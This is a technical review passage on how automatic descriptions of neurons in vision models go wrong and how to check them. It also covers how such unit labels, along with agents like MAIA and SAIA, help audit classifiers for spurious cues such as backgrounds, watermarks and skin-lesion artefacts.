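One unit in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* responds to both dog faces and cupcakes, which can look alike, but MILAN's description leaves out the cupcakes. A captioner that writes one short phrase tends to describe only the largest or most familiar group of exemplars. CLIP matching has the same weakness when it picks a single word, and so does an agent that stops experimenting once its first hypothesis succeeds.

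The exemplars that a description doesn't fit help to show whether it is wrong or is missing one of the neuron's meanings. A wrong description fits few of the exemplars, whereas one with a missing meaning fits many of them and leaves out a group that belongs together. Describing that group separately and joining the two descriptions with OR should then raise recall without lowering precision much.

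Descriptions that omit some of what a unit responds to also distort statistics about whole networks. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* looks for units that combine dissimilar things by measuring how much the words in each description differ in meaning. It finds that removing these units from a ResNet-18 harms accuracy less than removing random ones. But if the description of such a unit mentions only dog faces, this measure will miss it, so a count of these units will probably be too low.

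The opposite problem is a description that includes details the unit does not require. In the same test, Meissen and colleagues got "Wide open mouth (shouting/screaming expression)" for "mouth open" and "Wearing a headset with microphone" for "headphones". A likely cause is that strongly activating images show extreme cases, and some may be outliers. Captioners and agents that work mainly from such images are most prone to this error.

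Removing one detail at a time from a description and scoring the shorter version shows whether each detail helps. If "mouth open" predicts a neuron's activations as well as a longer description that also mentions shouting, the mention of shouting should be removed. The test needs images from the whole activation range and a score that falls when a description misses activating images. The AUC used by CoSy barely falls in that case.

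### Errors caused by the word list

CLIP matching often names an object when the unit responds to a colour or texture, as with "zebra" for stripes and "underwater" for blue. In Oikarinen and Weng's examples from the first block of ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect labelled several units "snorkeling", which fits a photograph full of blue water very well. MILAN described the same units mostly as responding to blue and green objects.

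The method can name simple properties in other cases, correctly labelling several colour units in the early layers of ResNet-152 and even a unit that responds to text. An object name in an early layer is therefore a reason to test the unit with plain images, but it doesn't prove an error. If a unit labelled as snorkelling responds strongly to a blue square, or one labelled as zebras to a striped cloth, the unit doesn't need what its label names to activate. Network Dissection handles low-level concepts well, so it can serve as a second check.

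When the list of candidate labels lacks the right one, the nearest match can be too narrow, too broad or merely related. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (CSP) describes a ResNet-101 unit that responds to natural scenes with several trees. CSP first labelled it "cedar of Lebanon", a single species, while other methods chose broad labels such as "outdoor scene". After a vision-language model added "natural forest setting" to the list, CSP chose that label, and images generated from it activated the unit more than images generated from any other label.

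Researchers can check any list the same way by asking a VLM to write a few candidate labels from the exemplars, adding them to the list, and running the matching again. A changed label suggests that the original list was inadequate, provided that the new label also scores better on fresh images.

This experiment also gives a rough idea of how often a better word is missing from the original list. CSP at full strength switched to a VLM-written label for 303 of 800 units (38%), even though the original list contained the ImageNet-21k class names, and CLIP-Dissect switched for 278 (35%). A switch does not prove that the old label was wrong, although adding the VLM's labels usually raised the scores.

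### Over-correction

Contrastive images can remove part of the right answer along with the concept that accompanies it. For the elephant feature, the contrastive images showed other animals from the same habitat. Subtracting their embeddings removed much of what elephants share with other animals, and CSP chose "elephant tree", which is a plant. Methods without the subtraction correctly chose "elephant".

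The risk is greatest when exemplars and contrastive images are nearly identical. If two embeddings of length 1 have a cosine similarity of s, subtracting the full projection of one onto the other leaves a vector of length √(1 − s²). In the skin-lesion study, s averaged 0.96, leaving a length of only 0.28, so small accidental differences can determine the label. Subtracting half the projection leaves √(1 − 0.75s²), or about 0.56.

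The results fit this explanation. When the candidate labels included the VLM's contrastive candidates, CSP's simulation correlation was 0.22 at full strength and 0.25 at half strength. When the only labels were the eight diagnostic classes, CSP scored 0.12 at full strength, while SemanticLens, which subtracts no contrastive images, scored 0.18.

Deleting words, as FALCON does, could cause a similar error, as could telling a VLM to name only what is absent from a second grid. Generating the label with the contrastive images at full strength, at half strength and without them can reveal the error. If the label changes from an animal to a plant, the exemplars will usually show which version is wrong.

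### Fluent descriptions of units without a pattern

CLIP-Dissect assigns a concept to every unit. It labelled one first-layer unit of ResNet-152 "music", although neither MILAN nor the human annotators found a clear concept for that unit. Oikarinen and Weng think the label is wrong.

VLM prompts can have the same effect by assuming that a pattern exists. When Meissen and colleagues show only exemplars, they tell the VLM that the images share a visual pattern and ask it for a label and a reason for choosing it. Neither their prompts nor those in *Contrastive Semantic Projection* offer the option of answering that the images have nothing in common. A VLM can answer such a prompt by naming an incidental feature, and a written reason may make the answer more convincing.

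Several studies have tested whether scores fall when a description has no real basis:

- **Shuffled captions.** *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* shuffled the captions of the image patches, so that they no longer matched the activations. The average simulation correlation fell from 0.35 to −0.01.
- **Random samples.** *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared explanations written from a neuron's top samples with ones written from random samples. For neurons that the study classes as visual, the scores were 0.160 and 0.140. For text neurons, the gap was much larger, at 0.240 and 0.149.
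- **Untrained networks.** *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. Their features received explanation scores surprisingly similar to those from trained models.

The shuffling result shows that the simulation score does not reward fluent text alone. The result for visual neurons is less reassuring, because choosing the top samples barely improved the explanations. The study scored these explanations only on samples from each neuron's top 20, so it does not show whether either kind of explanation can distinguish images that activate the neuron from images that don't.

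A feature of an untrained network with random weights can respond consistently to some simple property of the input, so its description may be correct. A high score then shows that the description predicts the activations, but not that the network learned the concept. Describing an untrained copy of the network is therefore a useful control for any method, not only for the formulas of La Rosa and colleagues.

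Images on which a unit is inactive provide another test of its description. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* included six such images in a survey on two features. The language model used to simulate the activations correctly predicted no activation for four of the six. Seven of the 16 human participants got all or almost all six right, and these seven had written more detailed descriptions than the others.

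### Letting a method decline

A method needs a rule for leaving a unit undescribed. The simplest is a minimum score, such as the SoftWPMI cut-off of 0.16 for CLIP-Dissect. Oikarinen and Weng chose the lowest cut-off at which the remaining labels averaged 0.75 in their own ratings, where 1 is a good match and 0.5 a partial one. The labels below it still averaged 0.53, so this cut-off discards many labels that are at least partly right. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) applies CLIP-Dissect to vision transformers with an adaptive cut-off rather than a fixed one, which makes sense if scores from different layers are not comparable.

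A significance test, such as the one that Bykov and colleagues use in INVERT, can also check a label, but searching a long list of labels makes chance matches likely. If a method tries 1,000 labels on a unit that responds to none of them, about 50 will pass at the usual 5% level. A simple correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of labels tried. With tens of thousands of images, even a very weak relationship can pass, so the size of the effect matters too.

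*On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024) uses a stricter rule. It retrieves new photographs from Google Images for each label and confirms the label only if at least 80% of them activate the unit. For one unit, "cross walk" passed because 88.7% of the photographs activated it. The rule confirmed labels for 27 units with GPT-4, 20 with a symbolic method called Concept Induction, and 8 with CLIP-Dissect. It should be combined with a comparison against unrelated photographs, because a unit that is active on 85% of all images would probably pass with almost any label. The study also runs a significance test on held-out photographs.

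For a VLM, the prompt can offer the option directly, as *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* does. The annotation scheme in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) suggests possible options. It has separate categories for features with several distinct groups of images and for features with no common pattern. Its "semantic" category also includes concepts that are hard to express in a single word, so a unit that is difficult to name isn't counted as one without a pattern.

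A refusal rule should be tested, for example by mixing in sham units, each represented by randomly chosen images, and counting how many the method describes. Some descriptions will mention something the images happen to share, but a method that confidently names a concept for nearly every sham unit cannot identify units that have no pattern.

### How often these errors occur

Nobody seems to have published a count of these errors by type for vision models. Researchers selected the spider, crowd and cupcake examples, so these cases show which errors can happen but not how often.

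The closest breakdown of errors concerns language models. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examined 100 descriptions that an automatic judge had scored as complete failures against existing labels. In 43.5% of cases, the existing automatic label was poor, so a low agreement score can come from a bad reference label. Another 27% were errors by the model that wrote the new description, 18% involved features that were active too rarely to describe, and 11% were mistakes by the judge. These percentages apply only to apparent failures, not to automatic labels in general.

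Meissen and colleagues found that for 281 of their 512 face features (55%), neither random nor generated negatives led to a description with an F1 above 0.75. That figure includes both poor descriptions and features that may have no simple description. In their test with 14 known attributes, where a right answer exists, two descriptions named a different property ("dark hair" and "red lipstick") and at least two added unnecessary detail. Fourteen cases are too few for a reliable rate, and rendered faces are simpler than most photographs.

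### From symptom to check

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The label also fits similar images that activate the unit weakly | It names a companion of the true cue | Test images that show one without the other |
| The label names something outside the active region | The method described the context | Describe the active region alone, then test object and surroundings separately |
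| The description would suit many units | The captioner lacks the concept, or the captions are generic | Use it to predict the activations of other units in the layer |
| The description fits few exemplars | The method named the wrong thing | Ask a second VLM about each exemplar |
| A coherent group of exemplars does not fit | A second meaning is missing | Describe that group separately and score both descriptions joined by OR |
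| The description fits the top images but misses weaker ones | It contains unnecessary detail | Remove one detail at a time and score again over the whole range |
| A unit in an early layer has an object name | CLIP matched the whole photograph | Try plain colours and textures |
| A label from a fixed list is oddly narrow or broad | The right word is missing | Add labels written by a VLM and match again |
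| The label changes subject when contrastive images are added | Over-correction | Compare full strength, half strength and no subtraction |
| The description is fluent but the exemplars share nothing obvious | The unit may have no describable pattern | Score on new images, and run the method on sham units |

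## Finding spurious features in a classifier through its unit labels

Labels with some of these errors can still help someone look for spurious features, because a suspicious label is only a reason to investigate further. Suppose a dog classifier has learned to associate corgis with beaches. Its accuracy on ordinary test photographs won't reveal this, because the corgis there are on beaches too. But some of its units may respond to sand, and searching the labels for "beach" would find them.

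An audit of this kind has five steps:

1. Label the units in one or more layers.
2. Search the labels for cues that should not matter to a class.
3. Check that the class depends on the units with those labels.
4. Delete the units, give them less weight, or retrain the network.
5. Test the result on images in which the cue no longer goes with the class.

The third step is necessary because a label describes only what activates a unit. Each unit in the last hidden layer adds its activation times a weight to the score of each class. For example, a hypothetical watermark unit with an activation of 6 and a weight of 0.01 adds 0.06 to a class's score, while a palm-tree unit with an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.9 adds 1.8. Both labels look suspicious, but only the palm-tree unit has much effect on that class.

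For earlier layers, researchers delete the unit and measure the change, or trace the class score back through the network. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) instead proposes sorting a class's images by how strongly they show the cue and comparing the model's accuracy at the two ends of the ranking. If the accuracy is the same, the auditor can stop investigating the cue.

### Deleting units that respond to text

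*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* reports an audit with MILAN in which the researchers planted a spurious cue. They took ten ImageNet classes with 1,000 training images each, printed the correct class name in the corner of half of the images, and trained a ResNet-18 from scratch. All 1,000 test images carried a random class name, which was usually wrong. The network classified 58.8% of them correctly, compared with 69.9% of images without the misleading text.

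MILAN labelled 1,024 units, and the researchers found 300 text units by searching the labels for "text", "word" and "letter". They deleted each one individually to measure how much accuracy fell on held-out images like those used in training, then deleted the units cumulatively, starting with the least important. Deleting 13 raised accuracy on the misleading images by 4.9 points, closing 44% of the gap. When they ordered all 1,024 units the same way without using the labels, the gain was less than one point, so the labels helped.

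The 4.9-point gain is a best case, because the researchers used the misleading images to decide when to stop deleting units. An auditor who doesn't yet have such images could stop when accuracy on the held-out images begins its permanent decline. Stopping there deletes 8 units and gains 3.1 points.

The order of deletion may have limited the gain. Half of the held-out images have the correct name printed on them, so a unit that helps the network read names looks useful and is deleted late. One could instead measure importance on a separate set of images with wrong names printed on them.

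A keyword search also misses related wording. MILAN labelled one unit in another network "Signs and screens". Such a unit could well respond to writing, but its label contains none of the three words.

### Face units, and what the wording of labels predicts

The same paper uses a label search to check whether blurring the faces in a training set keeps a network from learning about faces. The researchers labelled units in 12 classifiers trained on a blurred version of ImageNet and the same units in classifiers trained on the ordinary version. They inspected every unit whose label mentioned a face, head, nose, eyes or mouth, and found 213 face units in the ordinary models and 142 in the models trained on blurred images.

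Blurring therefore removed only about a third of the face units. Several of the rest responded mostly to women's faces or to Asian faces. The counts include only units whose MILAN descriptions used one of the five words, so the true numbers are probably higher. The audit stops at the second step. It shows that these models can detect unblurred faces, but it does not test whether any class depends on them.

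The researchers also tested whether the wording of a label predicts how much a unit matters. They ranked the units of an ImageNet ResNet-18 by each of seven properties of their labels, such as the number of nouns or adjectives, and deleted the units in that order, 2% at a time. Accuracy fell faster when they started with units whose labels had many adjectives or prepositions than when they deleted units at random or started with units whose labels had many nouns. Depth may explain part of this, since adjectives are most common in the labels of early layers, and all later layers depend on those.

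Labels that join dissimilar things were useful for finding weaknesses. MILAN's label for one unit included both animals and vehicles, and the unit had strong connections to the classes "amphibian", "hermit crab" and "jeep". When the researchers pasted a military vehicle into an unrelated photograph, the network predicted "amphibian". This is one chosen example, but it shows how a label can lead researchers to a specific test they might not otherwise think of running.

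### Keeping the units that pass an agent's tests

Rott Shaham and colleagues used MAIA to choose which units to keep in a ResNet-18 classifier that distinguishes four dog breeds in Spawrious, a dataset of generated images. Each breed appears with a certain type of background during training, but the pairings change in the test set.

The researchers first used a sparse regression, which pushes most weights to zero, to pick the 50 most informative of the 512 units in the final layer. MAIA then tested each one, often by placing all four breeds in different surroundings. It could call a unit "selective" only if it responded to a single breed in every setting, and had to answer "spurious" if in doubt. MAIA kept 22 units, and the researchers refitted the last layer on those, using data that still had the misleading backgrounds. The table compares this with other ways of choosing units.

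| How the units were chosen | Units | Data for the last layer | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| original network | 512 | misleading | 73.1% |
| sparse regression | 50 | misleading | 77.9% |
| sparse regression | 22 | misleading | 75.7% |
| at random from the 50 | 22 | misleading | 70.5% |
| MILAN labels that mention dogs | 23 | misleading | 78.6% |
| the same, with captions by GPT-4V | 23 | misleading | 69.0% |
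| MAIA | 22 | misleading | 83.7% |
| sparse regression | 147 | balanced | 83.0% |
| sparse regression | 22 | balanced | 86.5% |

MAIA's selection is 10.6 points more accurate than the original network, but 4.8 of those points come from the sparse regression that produced the 50 candidates. The random selections varied by about 5 points, so small differences in the table mean little, but MAIA's lead over the labels is large enough to take seriously.

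The selections based on captions probably did worse because a caption such as "corgi" doesn't show whether the unit responds to corgis anywhere or only to corgis on a beach. MAIA can test this with an image of a corgi in the snow.

MAIA had two advantages that it would not have in a real audit of a classifier for photographs. Its instructions listed the five backgrounds in the network's training images, though not which breed appeared with each one. Its image generator, Stable Diffusion v1.5, is also closely related to the version that produced the dataset, so its test pictures probably looked much like the training images.

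### Cues missing from the auditor's list

Both audits looked for a cue the researchers knew was there. SemanticLens can help when the cue is unknown, because it also identifies units that match nothing on the auditor's list. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* illustrates this with the class "ox" in an ImageNet ResNet-50.

To check how a classifier recognizes oxen, the auditor writes one list of valid cues, such as curved horns and a wide muzzle, and another of spurious ones. SemanticLens compares each unit's average exemplar with both lists. A separate method traces the class score back through the network to measure each unit's relevance to the class. When the researchers first did this, some relevant units matched nothing on either list. The researchers inspected these units and found that they responded to Indian people, palm trees and watermarks,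 all of which often appear in ImageNet's pictures of oxen. They could then add these cues to the spurious list.

To test whether the cues affect predictions, they generated pictures with the cues and compared their "ox" scores with those of real ox photographs. When each picture had only one cue, the scores separated the two sets almost perfectly (AUC above 0.98). When the pictures combined the cues, showing an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five predictions for over half of them. So the cues affected predictions mainly in combination. The image generator may have added an ox to some of the carts, which would exaggerate the result.

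A comparison with a second network is more convincing. A VGG-16 had relevant units for carts and savanna but, unlike the ResNet, none for palm trees. When the generated pictures showed palm trees in place of savanna, the ResNet reacted much more than the VGG-16, as expected from the labels.

The researchers extended the audit to 26 other classes and found that each had at least one relevant unit that matched no valid cue. For example, units for snow were relevant to "shovel", and units for children were relevant to "screwdriver". The audit probably overstates the problem, because each list of valid cues has only about 15 phrases, and a unit that matches none of them could still respond to a legitimate part of the object.

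### Skin lesions and X-rays

The SemanticLens researchers also audited a VGG-16 classifier that separates melanoma from other skin lesions. They took the valid cues from the ABCDE rule, a dermatologists' checklist (asymmetry, border, colour, diameter, evolving), and listed hairs, band-aids, reddish skin, rulers, dark image corners and skin markings as spurious. They used a CLIP model trained on skin images to match the classifier's units to these cues.

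The network had units for all of the most strongly suspected spurious features. Units for red skin and blue band-aids were highly relevant to the "other" class, and one for a ruler's scale was slightly more relevant to melanoma. The researchers then tried two corrections. In one, they deleted 40 of the 512 units in the second-to-last layer. In the other, they removed the training images that contained these artefacts, pasted artefacts onto the remaining images at random, and retrained the network.

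On clean test images, both corrections helped a little, with accuracy on melanoma rising from 71.4% to 72.8%. In the test with added artefacts, only retraining made the network much less sensitive to them. When the researchers tinted the skin red, the network with deleted units still lost over 20 points of accuracy on non-melanoma images.

The most likely reason is that other units carry the same information. Suppose a cue adds 4 to the wrong class's score through 80 units, each contributing 0.05, and the right class normally leads by 1.5. Deleting the 40 units whose labels reveal the cue cuts its effect to 2, which still exceeds 1.5, so the prediction remains wrong. An auditor could miss this by counting deleted units, which would suggest the problem was half solved, or by checking only clean accuracy, which would improve slightly. The labels still helped with the correction that worked,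 because the researchers used the suspicious units' exemplars to find the training images they needed to remove.

*Contrastive Semantic Projection* covers the same kind of images but goes no further than labelling. It describes 64 sparse autoencoder features of a CLIP model for skin lesions, using 16 exemplars and 16 contrastive images for each. Adding a VLM's suggestions to the list of diagnoses raised the simulation correlation by an average of 13% across the labelling methods when the VLM saw only exemplars, and by 35% when it also saw the contrastive images, but the correlations stayed low even then.

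Better labels matter in such an audit because a wrong label can make a legitimate feature look spurious. The feature that several methods mislabelled "trichoscopic close-up" would look spurious to an auditor, but it seems to respond to streaks in a nail, and deleting it could do harm. Another feature's label changed from "hair shafts present" to "dense scalp hairs". A search for hair, one of the cues on the SemanticLens list, would find that feature under either label. The study does not test whether a diagnosis depends on any of these features, or what happens when they are removed.

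Whether a cue is spurious depends on the task. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* found features for tubes, lines and pacemakers in a model that interprets X-rays, alongside features for an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs. A model that describes the whole X-ray should recognise a pacemaker, but a classifier for heart disease might use it as a shortcut, since a pacemaker shows that a doctor has already found a problem.

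### Searching thousands of labels

Reading every label becomes impractical in large models, so *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) uses a language model to do it. The study takes 4,096 directions from the last four layers of a CLIP vision transformer and describes each with up to five concepts, without running any images through the network. GPT-5-mini then rates how closely each description relates to backgrounds or locations, from 1 to 5, and the study sets every direction rated 3 or higher to zero. This is intended to make CLIP more reliable on Waterbirds, a dataset that tests whether a model recognises birds or their backgrounds.

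A language model can recognise that "bamboo forest" is a background even if the auditor never thought of bamboo. But this procedure uses only the descriptions to choose what to delete, so it skips the third step. It can remove directions the classifier never used, and a mistake in a description can cause a wrong deletion.

One can instead find the units most relevant to a class first and label only those. *AnyBottle* points out that selecting units this way also makes it practical to use an agent such as MAIA.

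Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same layer from different random starting points learn different features. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, matched features between such autoencoders by direction, then removed a feature and its match separately and compared the effects on the model's output. The two removals had nearly the same effect for 12% to 70% of the matched pairs, depending on the model, layer and number of features. An auditor who finds a "watermark" feature and removes it successfully should therefore repeat the work with a second autoencoder before drawing conclusions about the model itself.

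### Cues that the labels miss

Some cues never appear in the labels because the probing set contains few or no examples of them. The skin-lesion audit took its exemplars from 2,533 images, so an artefact that appeared in three of them would have made up very little of any unit's exemplar set.

Other cues are present in the exemplars but hard to describe. *Ensuring medical AI safety*, a 2025 study of spurious cues in medical models, distinguishes objects with a clear location, such as band-aids and rulers, from slight shifts in colour or brightness between scanners. A captioner will readily mention a band-aid but is unlikely to mention that 15 X-rays are all slightly darker than average, especially without brighter ones for comparison.

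According to the study, a cue can lie in a single neuron, a circuit of several neurons, or a direction that combines many. Labels for single neurons can easily miss cues in circuits and directions. For example, a brightness direction might add a little to the activations of hundreds of neurons, each with a sensible label for something else.

For these reasons, an audit that finds no suspicious labels does not clear a classifier.

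### Audits that start from the output

An auditor can also look directly for inputs on which the classifier does badly, without examining its units. Rott Shaham and colleagues tried this by giving MAIA the class probabilities of an ImageNet ResNet-152 instead of a unit's activations. They asked it to find settings in which a class's probability drops even though the object is present, or types of the object that the network prefers. For some classes, such as "flagpole", MAIA found no clear preference. The researchers describe the experiment as exploratory and say it reveals only broad categories of failure.

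SAIA, the agent by Li and colleagues that tests its conclusions on new pictures, has a more thorough evaluation. On the models with strong built-in cues, a language-model judge preferred SAIA's conclusions to those of simpler methods about 60% of the time, where 50% would be a tie. Ten further models each had two cues. When a model needed both, as in a bench detector that responds best to wooden benches on beaches, SAIA found both cues in four of five cases, while a version of MAIA never found both. When either cue was enough, SAIA found both in only one of five cases, and it tends to stop once it has found one.

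Every model in this benchmark has a cue to find, and SAIA is instructed to reveal biases, so the results don't show how often it would report a bias in a model that has none.

Li and colleagues also ran SAIA on two widely used models, a CLIP encoder and YOLOv8, a detector used for autonomous driving. For CLIP, the score is the similarity between an image and a text such as "A picture of a scientist". They checked the conclusions on both real and generated photographs. Each cell below gives the average score with the cue, then without it.

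| Model and concept | Cue | Generated images | Real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | classroom | 0.22, 0.17 | 0.25, 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | traditional laboratory | 0.22, 0.16 | 0.21, 0.17 |
| YOLOv8, biker | view from behind or at 45 degrees | 0.35, 0.32 | 0.18, 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | crosswalk | 0.54, 0.33 | 0.49, 0.07 |

All four differences have the same direction in real photographs, but their sizes change a lot. The gap for teachers shrinks from 0.05 to 0.02, and the gap for a fifth concept, wine glasses, shrinks from 0.06 to 0.01. For pedestrians, it doubles from 0.21 to 0.42. Real photographs with and without a crosswalk also differ in other ways, such as how far away the people are, so the larger gap may not come from the crosswalk alone. This result is worth testing with edited photographs because a driving system that overlooks people away from crosswalks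 would be dangerous.

A full ten-round run of SAIA costs about $3, and most runs are shorter. Because SAIA needs only the output score, it can detect a cue that is spread over many units. It cannot identify which units to delete, but the skin-lesion results suggest that this matters little if the classifier is going to be retrained.

### Audits that look for failing groups of images

Another approach sorts images into groups by class and cue, for example landbirds on land and landbirds on water, and measures accuracy in each. The lowest result, called the worst-group accuracy, can be low even when the average is high. In a comparison published in *SAGE* (2026), the method LfF averages 91.2% on Waterbirds but only 78.0% in the worst group. DFR, which learns from images with known groups, reaches 92.9% in the worst group, and DISC, which needs no group labels, reaches 88.7%.

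Correcting a classifier that relies on a spurious cue is difficult when it isn't known which images contain the cue. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares correction methods, and all but one require a label for the cue on each image. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) avoids these labels by using the tendency of images affected by a spurious feature to be scattered in the network's feature space. It reports a gain of more than 20% in worst-group accuracy over ordinary training, without anyone having to name the cue.

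When balanced images are available, refitting on them is hard to beat. In the dog-breed experiment, refitting the last layer on 320 images in which breed and background were unrelated gave 86.5% with 22 units, compared with 83.7% for the units MAIA selected through its experiments. Collecting 320 such images is probably less work than supervising an agent on 50 units, provided the auditor already knows the cue is the background.

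Unit labels are most useful when the auditor does not already know which spurious cue to look for. Searching for groups of images on which the classifier fails only works if some images show the cue without the class, or the class without the cue. If every ox in the dataset stands near a cart, no group will fail. But if a unit that contributes to the "ox" prediction is labelled "cart", the auditor may still suspect that the classifier relies on carts. The auditor can then collect or generate images of oxen without carts and carts without oxen, and measure the accuracy on each group.
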